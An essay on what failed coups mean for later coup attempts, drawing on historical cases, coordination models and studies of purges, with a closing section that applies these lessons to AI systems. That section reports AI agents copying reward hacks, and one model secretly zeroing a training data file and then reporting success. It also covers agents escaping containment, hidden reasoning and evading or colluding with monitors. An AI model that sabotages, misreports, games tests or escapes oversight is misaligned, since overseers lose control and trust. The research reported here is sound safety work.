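Early release raises the chance of a later success from zero to 5 per cent in the first version and has no effect in the second. Anyone who looks only at the successes has almost no way to tell the two versions apart, because they differ in what happened to the people who failed and stayed out of power.

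The historian Thomas Weber argues in the bpb issue that people who study only the collapse of German democracy in 1933 may identify the wrong causes, and that they could learn more from countries where democracy survived that year. His example is the Netherlands, whose political system could absorb many kinds of shock, so the Dutch did not have to foresee the particular danger they faced.

Four hand-picked cases are enough to show that a leader can fail publicly and bloodily, state his aims in open court, go to prison, and still govern the country a decade later. They also show some of the ways this happens, such as through a sympathetic judge or a president who needs votes. To find out how often it happens, a researcher would have to list failed attempts without regard to what came next and follow every leader on the list, including those who, like Buchrucker, never took power.

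## What a failed attempt does to the chances of the next

A list of failed leaders would still miss the coups in which one group fails and another succeeds. For a ruler who has just survived an attempt, it hardly matters whether the next plotters are the same people. In each of these five countries, a successful coup followed a failed one within five years:

| Country | Failed attempt | Successful coup | Who led the second coup | Part in defeating the first |
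|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 16 June 1955 | September 1955 | Eduardo Lonardi, a retired general | None |
| Chile | 29 June 1973 | 11 September 1973 | Augusto Pinochet, head of the army | Helped to put it down, then promoted |
| Portugal | 16 March 1974 | 25 April 1974 | A movement of mostly junior officers | None; the first rebels had belonged to it |
| Gabon | 7 January 2019 | 30 August 2023 | Brice Oligui Nguema, head of the presidential guard | None known, but promoted afterwards |
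| Niger | 31 March 2021 | 26 July 2023 | Abdourahamane Tchiani, head of the presidential guard | His guards defeated it |

In Argentina and Portugal, the second coup largely continued the first. Naval aircraft bombed the centre of Buenos Aires in June 1955 in an attempt to kill President Juan Perón. He survived, but about 300 people died. The army stayed loyal then, but in September the navy and some army units joined Lonardi's revolt. In Portugal, a single regiment drove towards Lisbon in March 1974 and turned back when nobody joined it. The government arrested about 200 men but left most of the movement's organisers free. Less than six weeks later, those organisers tried again with units across the country.

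In both Chile and Niger, an officer who had helped defeat a coup attempt later overthrew the president. General Carlos Prats, the head of Chile's army, defeated a tank regiment's revolt in June 1973 with the help of Pinochet, his deputy. Other generals forced Prats out in August, and President Salvador Allende replaced him with Pinochet, whom he believed to be loyal. Pinochet seems to have joined the plot only two days before the coup. In Niger, Tchiani's guards drove off an attack on the palace two days before Mohamed Bazoum became president. Bazoum kept Tchiani in his post, and the guards detained Bazoum in 2023, reportedly when he was about to replace Tchiani.

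A lieutenant colonel led the failed attempt in Chile, a lieutenant led the one in Gabon, and a captain reportedly led the one in Niger. Generals led all three successes. This fits Albrecht and colleagues' finding that officers at the top of a regime succeed much more often. A ruler who survives a captains' revolt usually comes to depend more on the generals who stayed loyal, and those generals are best placed to remove him.

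These pairs are as unrepresentative as the careers of Hitler and Chávez, since each is on the list only because a success followed. Many rulers promote a loyal officer after a failed coup and never regret it. During a coup attempt in Sierra Leone in March 1971, Joseph Momoh passed intelligence to President Siaka Stevens, who then put him in charge of the army. Momoh stayed loyal for 14 years, until Stevens retired and handed him the presidency.

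### What other officers learn from a failure

A failed coup may discourage officers who had nothing to do with it. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, models a coordination problem like the one Singh described, in which officers want to join a coup only if others do. If the regime survives an attempt, every officer sees that it is fairly strong and knows that the others see it too. Each then expects the others not to join another coup, so he doesn't either. Little shows that officers may refrain from further coups no matter how dissatisfied they become.

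In a simplified version with invented numbers, an army has 100 officers and the regime will fall if enough of them rebel. Nobody knows how many are needed, and every number from 1 to 100 seems equally likely. Forty officers rebel, with a 40 per cent chance of success, and fail. Everyone now knows that it takes more than 40, so a second revolt of the same size would fail too. A revolt of 60 officers would have had a 60 per cent chance before, but now has a 33 per cent chance, because it would succeed for only 20 of the 60 remaining possibilities (41 to 60).

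An officer who will accept even odds used to need 49 others to join him, and now he needs 69. If he doubts that 69 will join, he won't rebel, and neither will anyone who thinks as he does. Worse grievances might persuade him to accept longer odds, but he still won't rebel if he expects to be alone.

Little's model also has other equilibria, or sets of self-confirming expectations, and in some of these the coups continue. If all the officers in the example expect a revolt of 80, its chance of success is 67 per cent and each of them has a reason to take part. The same army, with the same grievances, can therefore be quiet or rebellious depending on what its officers expect of one another. A disputed election or news that the president is ill might change their expectations.

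Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, reach a similar result in a more general model, in which people also receive new information over time. Calm and crisis can alternate even though the regime's real strength never changes. That strength may determine whether the regime eventually falls, but not when it falls or how many attacks it survives first. Perón, for example, survived an army revolt in 1951 before he was overthrown.

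What officers learn from a failed coup should depend on why it failed. *The Morning After*, a summary of research on purges published in The Journal of Politics, states that coups often fail partly by chance, for reasons that range from bad weather to a poor network connection. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a coup has a 60 per cent chance against a weak regime and a 20 per cent chance against a strong one. The first attempt then has a 40 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the regime is weak drops from one-half to one-third, and a second attempt of the same kind has a 33 per cent chance. One failure therefore lowers the next plotters' chances by only about seven percentage points, whereas it made the same revolt hopeless in the army of 100 officers. The next plotters may also recover those points by avoiding the first group's mistakes.

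A failed coup can encourage other officers by showing them that others in the army are willing to rebel and can organise in secret. Whether they draw that lesson or conclude that the regime is strong probably depends on how close the rebels came to winning.

### How rulers use a failed coup

Rulers also learn from a failed coup, and dictators usually respond by taking more power for themselves. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* accompanies a statistical study of dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. The study scores each ruler's personal control from 0 to 1, using eight indicators such as whether he promotes officers for loyalty, has his own paramilitary force, and chooses the ruling party's leaders. The score rose by an average of 0.009 in years without a coup attempt and 0.06 in years when the ruler survived one. In the study's model, a typical ruler's score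 rises from 0.37 to 0.50 in the two years after a failed coup.

Dictators who face coups may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also compared 23 rulers who had survived a coup with rulers who had been overthrown in one. They weighted the overthrown rulers so that the two groups' scores followed a similar path before the coup. Since luck helps decide which coups succeed, the two groups should otherwise be fairly alike. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' average score was 0.06 higher than the comparison group's. The match is imperfect because the overthrown rulers may have been weaker in ways their earlier scores did not capture.

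The researchers found that other violent shocks did not have the same effect. The average score dropped sharply after a failed assassination and then recovered slowly, and it dipped a little after the start of a civil war. This suggests that a failed coup does more than give a dictator an excuse, since an assassination attempt should serve that purpose just as well. The researchers think a coup forces people inside the regime to choose sides, so the ruler finds out whom he can trust, whereas a lone gunman's attack reveals little about the cabinet or the generals. They also found that scores rose after failed coups but not in the years just before them, which makes it less likely that the rulers' growing power had provoked the coups.

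The effect is clearest in the first few years. Over a ruler's whole time in office, it shrinks to about 0.05 in the yearly data and is statistically indistinguishable from zero in most versions of the analysis. Most of the early increase concerns the armed forces, especially promotion for loyalty and purges of officers.

Stevens did much of this in Sierra Leone within weeks. He brought in troops from neighbouring Guinea to protect him, paid his own soldiers to accept disarmament, and proposed a new paramilitary force 11 days after the coup attempt. His government later executed the general who had led the attempt. Stevens's score rose from 0.25 to 0.59, and no coup removed him. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi also took much more power after a failed coup in 1975, but soldiers tried again in 1980 and 1993, failing both times. He ruled until a civil war in 2011. Gaddafi's measures may therefore have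 done more to make coups fail than to deter them.

A failed coup does not push every ruler towards dictatorship. An earlier study even found that a failed coup roughly doubles an autocracy's chance of becoming democratic in the next three years. Powell, a co-author of that study, re-examined its evidence with Smith and Chacha in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (2019). Six of the 13 transitions behind the finding had followed a recent successful coup as well as a failed one. In several others, the dictator had fallen by other means, such as assassination or mass protests. In most of the African cases that they examined closely, the move to democracy was already under way when the coup failed. The officers who rebelled in Mali in July 1991, for instance, were trying to prevent a planned handover to elected civilians.

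Zambia fits the earlier finding best. President Kenneth Kaunda had already promised a referendum on one-party rule when soldiers tried to overthrow him in June 1990. Afterwards he allowed a multiparty election instead of the referendum, and lost. Even in Zambia, though, protests had begun to push Kaunda toward reform before the coup attempt.

Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually helps a ruler go further in the direction he had already chosen, because it exposes his opponents and gives him a legal reason to remove them. Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, used a failed coup in 1982 to strengthen his one-party state. In Burkina Faso, members of the presidential guard tried to stop a transition to democracy in September 2015, and the interim parliament dissolved the guard in response. Voters elected a president two months later, but other officers overthrew him in January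 2022, and another group overthrew them that September.

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, add that coups that coincide with mass protests tend to lead to more democracy. Without such protests, successful coups tend to lead to more autocracy, but failed ones have no such systematic effect. The finding on failed coups and the evidence on dictators' personal power can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. A dictator can take power away from his generals and ministers without making the country noticeably less democratic, since ordinary people had little say to begin with.

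### Whether purges work

After a failed coup, dictators dismiss ministers as well as officers. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022), a study of more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies, found that failed coups led to more dismissals, particularly of senior ministers and those in strategic posts. The one recorded attempt to reproduce the study had mixed results.

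These purges seem to help the ruler stay in office. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, found that authoritarian leaders who purged their rivals after surviving a coup lasted longer, and that harsher purges were associated with longer rule. Democratic leaders gained nothing from purges, and changing the military budget did not help either. Part of the association may exist because only a ruler who is already secure can risk a very harsh purge.

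The effect of a purge seems to depend heavily on its timing. Across autocracies, purges are associated with more coups, since people who expect to lose their posts have a reason to strike first. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators therefore tend to remove rivals when those rivals are temporarily unable to stage a coup. The weeks after a failed attempt are such a time, because the boldest plotters are in prison or in hiding and everyone else is eager to look loyal.

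On 10 December 1967 Algeria's ruler, Houari Boumédiène, dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council, most of them allies of the army commander, Tahar Zbiri. The purge provoked Zbiri to attempt a coup, and within five days he sent tanks towards the capital. Loyal forces stopped them. Boumédiène then carried out a second purge, abolished the general staff and took direct command of the armed forces. No coup followed the second purge, and he ruled until his death in 1978.

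A purge can still miss some conspirators. It also leaves military force under fewer commanders, which makes those who remain more dangerous if they turn against the government.

### The coup trap

All this suggests that a ruler should be safer after surviving a coup, at least for a while. Yet countries that have had coups are more likely to have others, a pattern known as the coup trap. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), John Londregan and Keith Poole analysed 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They found that poverty made coups much more likely, and that one coup made others more likely even after they allowed for the connection between coups and low income.

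Londregan and Poole studied governments that coups had overthrown. A new ruler who has just shown that force works is an obvious target for the next group of officers. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, fewer than 70 per cent of coup leaders are still in power the following year, and fewer than half last two years. But Sudduth and Bell found that leaders who bring down a whole regime with a strong and loyal coalition are much harder to remove, because they have already proved their strength.

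None of this shows that a failed coup makes the next one more likely. Dahl and Gleditsch say it does, but the same pattern would appear if some states were weak for decades. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, coup attempts have no influence on later ones. Twenty of the countries are fragile and have a 20 per cent chance of an attempt each year, while the other 80 are stable and have a 1 per cent chance. An average year has 4.8 attempts, four of them in fragile countries. A country that has just had an attempt is therefore probably fragile, and its average risk for the next year is about 17 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for a country that has not just had one. An analyst who did not know which countries were fragile would wrongly conclude that one attempt quadruples the risk of another.

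*When to Expect a Coup d'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) gives some idea of how much of the coup trap is real. Gassebner and his colleagues ran more than three million regressions on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011 to test 66 possible causes of coup attempts. When they compared countries within the same region, a history of coups was one of the most reliable predictors. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, which rules out permanent weaknesses as an explanation, having had a coup was no longer a reliable predictor. The time since the last coup still usually predicted attempts, provided that they tested its three mathematical terms together.

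The first of these changes is weaker evidence than it seems. Whether a country has had a coup before can change only once, so comparing the same country over time provides little data on the effect of a past coup. The result for timing is more informative because it suggests that, even within the same country, the risk of a coup is different shortly after an attempt than at other times.

That still doesn't prove that the first attempt caused the second. A temporary crisis could cause both, as may have happened in Chile. The economy was failing and the country was bitterly divided in June 1973, and both problems were just as bad in September. If the tank regiment had stayed in barracks that June, Allende might well have fallen anyway. The same could be true of Argentina in 1955 and Portugal in 1974, where the quarrel that led to the first attempt was still unresolved a few weeks or months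 later.

Researchers also disagree about which lasting weaknesses matter. Londregan and Poole emphasised poverty, but when Gassebner and colleagues tested many combinations of factors, slow growth, strikes and government crises reliably predicted coups, while income and democracy did not. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* suggests a way to reconcile these findings, reporting that rising poverty is most dangerous in regimes that mix elections with authoritarian rule, which have neither real legitimacy nor effective repression. An effect confined to one kind of regime could easily disappear from a worldwide average. Brosio (2025), in *The Coup Trap*, cites an influential measure of coup risk that combines past coups with the strength of civil society and the legitimacy of the regime.

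Whichever explanation is right, a ruler can reasonably take a failed coup as a sign of danger. The explanation matters more when he decides how to respond, since arresting the plotters will not help much if the danger comes from a stagnant economy or a government that few people accept.

### Failures after which the threat receded

Spain eventually escaped the trap after 1981. In November 1978, police uncovered a plan by Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero to seize the cabinet. A court sentenced him to seven months, and he kept his rank. On 23 February 1981, he led armed civil guards into parliament and held its members hostage, while a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. The coup collapsed by the next day, after the king opposed it on television.

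This time the courts sentenced the main leaders to 30 years in prison. In October 1982 the authorities discovered another plot and arrested the colonels who had planned to take power on the eve of an election. The Socialists won that election. Over the next few years the new government brought the army firmly under civilian control, and no later plot came close to success.

Spain fits Little's model quite well, because officers saw most of the army's commanders obey the king during the failed coup of 1981. But Spain also joined NATO in 1982 and the European Community in 1986, and grew richer. Any of these changes might have ended the threat of another coup even if officers had learned nothing from the failed one.

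In Turkey, the threat receded in a very different way. After the failed coup of July 2016, President Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and arrested thousands of soldiers. In 2017 voters narrowly approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power. Freedom House (2016) had warned within weeks of the coup that failed coups, like successful ones, usually do lasting damage to democracy. No second attempt followed in the next nine years, so Turkey adds to the evidence that rulers gather power after a failed coup and that harsh purges keep them in office.

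An earlier Turkish government had been more lenient. Colonel Talat Aydemir gave up a revolt in February 1962 in return for a promise that he would not be punished. After he tried again in May 1963 and failed, the state executed him. In 1971 the army's most senior commanders forced out the prime minister by threatening to take power. Executing Aydemir had stopped him from trying again, but other officers had always been better able to bring down a government.

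### How often a success follows

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often failed coups are followed by successful ones. Gassebner and colleagues report that 14 per cent of the coup attempts in their data came in a country that had already had one that calendar year, which allows a rough estimate for the first few months after an attempt.

Suppose that half of these repeat attempts followed a failure, and that half of those succeeded. Successes that followed a failure would then make up a quarter of the repeats, or 3.5 per cent of all attempts. Since about half of all attempts fail, about 7 per cent of failures would have been followed by a successful coup before the end of the same year, a window of about six months on average. The figure would be 28 per cent if every repeat were a success that followed a failure, so 7 per cent is only a plausible middle estimate.

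In an ordinary half-year, a country had a 1 to 2 per cent chance of a successful coup. In the months after a failed attempt, the chance was perhaps four or five times as high, though success was still unlikely. Much of the increase is probably because coups tend to happen in fragile countries and during unresolved crises.

The rate over five or ten years must be higher, but we can't tell from this figure by how much. It leaves out Gabon's second coup, for instance, which came more than four and a half years after the first. Anyone calculating the longer-term rate would have to decide how to treat short-lived successes. In Ghana, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led a mutiny in May 1979 and went to prison. About three weeks later, other soldiers freed him and put him in power. He handed over to an elected president that September, then overthrew that president at the end of 1981.

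Recent cases are hard to classify. Guinea-Bissau's army announced at the end of October 2025 that it had foiled a plot and arrested several officers. On 26 November other officers removed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, and a general widely seen as close to him took over. This looks like an exposed plot followed by a success within four weeks, after an earlier failed attempt in 2022. However, Embaló's opponents accused him of arranging his own overthrow to prevent the release of election results, in which case it was not a coup against him.

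Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power in Madagascar in October 2025 after weeks of street protests. The authorities had detained him in late 2023 on suspicion of inciting a mutiny and released him a few months later. The case counts towards the prior-warning rate if the suspicion was justified, but not towards the later-success rate, because he had made no earlier open attempt.

Benin's government defeated a coup attempt in December 2025 with military help from Nigeria. In January 2026 Burkina Faso's rulers said they had foiled a plot by Paul-Henri Damiba, the officer they had overthrown in 2022. A researcher measuring how often a coup succeeds within five years of a failed attempt or exposed plot should leave such cases undecided until a coup succeeds or the five years end. Counting them now as failures with no later success would make the rate look lower than it is.

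## How far the record of coups applies to AI systems

Even a complete count of coups and plots would describe only what people do. Officers have to recruit other people, they risk execution, and they can't copy themselves. AI systems differ in all these ways, and some of the differences would help a misaligned AI keep a plan secret, while others would help its developers discover it. The AI incidents and experiments of 2025 and 2026 involved cheating, sabotage in simulations, and escapes from test environments, but none of them shows an AI trying to take power.

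### Accomplices who may inform

A plot among copies of one AI model might be less likely to be betrayed than a plot among humans, since the copies share whatever goals their training gave them. If 1,000 sailors each had an independent 3 per cent chance of informing, their plot would have practically no chance of staying secret. If 1,000 copies of a model would all make the same decision, with a 3 per cent chance of informing, their plot would stay secret 97 per cent of the time.

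But copies of a model do not always behave alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave some 20,000 AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could submit correct code, which failed the test, or cheat by writing code designed to pass it, which its instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model, 44 per cent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated too, and the other 56 per cent did not. If each of 1,000 plotting copies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plan away because of something it had read, the chance of keeping the secret would fall from 97 to about 36 per cent.

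AI agents also break Machiavelli's rule against putting anything in writing, since they mostly cooperate through shared files and chats that their overseers can store and search. Agents that start each task afresh may find it hard to sustain a plot through such records. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted then cheated on a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent for agents with no such history.

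Copies with the same goals might not need to communicate if each could work out the same plan alone. Separating them may also be difficult. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication across isolated tasks among the findings from a test in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked the company's containment.

Whether one AI would inform on another seems to depend on the model. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Reporting a faulty test is easier than informing on a teammate, but a plotter would still have reason not to recruit such a model.

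AIs have also informed on people. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from the investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him at first, then passed the facts to a lawyer and warned investors, even though he had told it to stop. In another run, it deleted the record of the payment when he asked. A human plotter could not count on AI accomplices to stay silent without somehow making them loyal.

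### The people a coup still needs

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, thinks a human leader who uses AI to seize power could eventually replace most human accomplices with loyal AIs (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). Such a leader now needs officials and soldiers, who have scruples and want some justification for what they do. AI systems could do the officials' jobs with fewer objections, and robots might replace the soldiers. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of the AIs being secretly loyal to the leader could be enough, if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

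A misaligned AI acting for itself would have a similar problem at first, because it would depend on people to run power stations and make chips. It would have to deceive them or win them over, and either could expose it. Each job that passes from people to AIs would remove some potential informers. It would also weaken a check on those who have already seized power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because much of society was so dissatisfied with its rule. An AI that could run the economy without people would not need their cooperation.

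Davidson's 10 per cent figure depends on how the other 90 per cent of AIs behave. A ruler can do little about officers who wait to see which side is winning, but developers have more influence over what an AI does in a crisis. If they trained the other 90 per cent to report unlawful orders instead of waiting, most of the army would inform on a plotter. Nobody knows how reliably such training would work in a real emergency.

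### Testing an AI and reading its reasoning

Researchers can run the same scenario on an AI model many times, but a government can't repeat an attempted coup to see whether an officer joins it. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 AI models this way. In their scenario, a fictional project at an AI company is about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the AI agent working on the project objects. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times for each model and recorded whether the agent interfered without permission.

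| Model | Runs | Interfered and told the team | Interfered and hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten others | 200 | 70 | 0 |
| All | 240 | 88 | 12 |

The agents disclosed 88 of their 100 unauthorised acts. This is encouraging for anyone who expects misaligned AIs to reveal themselves, because an agent gives a clear warning when it overrides its instructions and admits doing so.

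Even the hidden sabotage left evidence. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already objected twice, and the project leader had restricted its right to post messages. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably just restart it, so it had to intervene subtly. It then replaced a data file with zeros, which made the training run useless, and reported that the run had succeeded. When the project leader asked specific questions about the run, it confessed. People investigating a coup plot can rarely count on finding such a written plan or getting truthful answers from the plotter.

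The order of events in that run also resembles what Neale suspected in the Royal Navy, where harsh punishment of small protests may have driven sailors to seize ships. The AI acted in secret only after its manager had limited its open protest. One simulated case can't show that limiting protest caused the sabotage, but developers could test this by running the scenario with and without the restriction.

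Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced misbehaviour, so their rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Clean results are also less reassuring than they look, because a model that secretly sabotaged 14 per cent of such runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 20 of them without sabotage. More runs would catch that model, but not one that recognises tests and behaves well in them. So far, though, suspecting a test has not reliably made an AI behave well. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12.

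Overseers can also damage their own ability to read an AI's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

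If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, it would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who read only its reasoning would have seen a modest drop in shortcuts, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less often.

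The model need not have intended to deceive anyone. Training rewarded solutions whose reasoning did not mention a shortcut, much as Armstrong's imaginary news-sorting AI learned to manipulate its readers without deciding to lie. Developers can avoid this mistake by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Google gave the run as an example of why it follows that policy. They may still miss other ways a model can hide things. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. The same model wrote out its plan for sabotage, however, so an AI that can hide a plan won't necessarily do so.

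Researchers can also look inside a model. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the detector is still crude, but even a skilled deceiver would find it hard to prepare for this kind of inspection.

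### What happens after a failure

Hitler and Chávez still wanted power when they left prison, and they tried a new method of getting it. Developers can prevent such a return by deleting a model whose attempt has failed, if nobody has kept or stolen a copy. They can also retrain the model, which no government could do to Chávez. Retraining might remove the unwanted goal, or it might remove only the goal's visible signs, as the penalty in Google's run did.

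The waiting model and the argument from replacement both suggest that the threat of deletion would make an AI act early. Both assume that the AI cares about its future influence, and the recent incidents do not show that current AI systems care about theirs.

After a model's attempt fails, its successors matter more than the model itself, and their training data may include news reports about the failure. Like the officers in Little's model, an AI that reads about a failed escape could conclude that the defences are strong, but it could also learn what nearly worked. Developers who publish the details of an incident help other companies protect themselves but may also teach future models. A specific gap is of little use to an AI once developers have closed it, although the method of finding it might still be useful.

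Vaid's results suggest that AIs can learn even from an unsuccessful example. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat when the shared record marked it as rejected, probably because they could see working code that passed the faulty test. But all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The agents had also seen the cheat while working, not during training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what a future model would learn from reading old news reports.

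### How quickly agents follow one another

Like Singh's officers, Vaid's agents tended to do what they thought the others already accepted. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents working alone, with no example to copy, also cheated more often after reading one sentence explaining that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it.

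This makes an AI's record of good behaviour less informative. An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly an hour later because of what it has seen other agents do, just as an officer with no disloyal plans may join a coup that seems to be winning. Testing the agents one at a time would have revealed little sign of trouble. Misbehaviour that spreads to many agents is easier to notice, but overseers have less time to stop it.

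Agents can also discourage one another from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 of 84 to 18. In another, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. When the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Similarly, a ruler who opposes a coup on television has the best chance of stopping it while officers are still undecided.

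These results all come from programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Copying a forbidden solution is also different from joining a conspiracy against developers. The results are therefore strong evidence that AIs influence one another's conduct, but only weak evidence about whether they would help one another seize power.

### AIs that watch one another

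Developers can have AIs monitor other AIs, just as rulers set rival security forces to watch the army. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. About a third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats still cheated, but a similar share cheated in another experiment before there were any cheats to copy.

Coup-proofing should be safer with AIs than with soldiers in one respect. A ruler's guards are of little use without weapons, but guards with weapons and access to the president can stage a coup themselves, as the heads of the presidential guards did in Niger and Gabon. An AI monitor can read another AI's work and raise an alarm without internet access or any control over computers. Developers can also use a weaker model for the job, one that could not take over if it tried.

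A monitor with no power of its own could still help a plot succeed by not reporting it, and its developers might never notice. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of plots. Together they miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still miss 10 per cent if they are copies of the same model and always make the same mistakes. The second monitor is also useless if both share the goals of the AI they are watching. Developers therefore have good reason to use monitors that other companies built in different ways.

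But they can't assume that one company's models will always be the loyal ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Some AI guards also need more knowledge than a simple reviewer does. OpenAI used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its containment, and they found new paths to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program. Finding these weaknesses before another model does is sensible, but the models that find them then know more about the defences than any others, much as palace guards know every door. OpenAI can limit the danger this knowledge poses by erasing what the models learned in each session, as long as the session's records don't end up in a later model's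 training data.

Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model, which might behave differently outside a test.

Many writers on coup-proofing think it makes armies fight less well, because rival forces do not share information or trust one another. Monitoring AIs has a similar drawback, since it slows them down and uses computing power that could do other useful work. A developer in a close race might be tempted to skimp on it.

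### How developers and governments reacted in 2026

OpenAI's recent experience is the best available test of whether developers respond to minor failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff saw while using a long-running model. The company's earlier tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards for the tests.

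OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring rules. Automated tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and if staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run.

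About a month later, on 20 September, another model escaped containment. The agent, which was in training, was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the web address filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

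OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with other incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, they found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. None of these acts looks like an attempt to gain lasting power, and the agents may just have pursued their tasks too persistently.

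The pause lasted until 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a run's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors from four organisations. This is close to what Shah wanted.

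This is a stronger response than Kokotajlo's remarks about weak warnings would suggest. Incidents that did limited damage led a leading company to stop training its best models twice in a few months and to accept some outside scrutiny. But the pauses were short, and the first round of repairs did not prevent the September escape. Most of the reported changes make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't show whether it would try to if it could. They are useful against a weak AI, but a much more capable one might find a gap that its developers had not thought of.

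Governments have done less so far. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes American lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation could change the consequences a developer faces for a failure, which the developer's own alarm cannot do.

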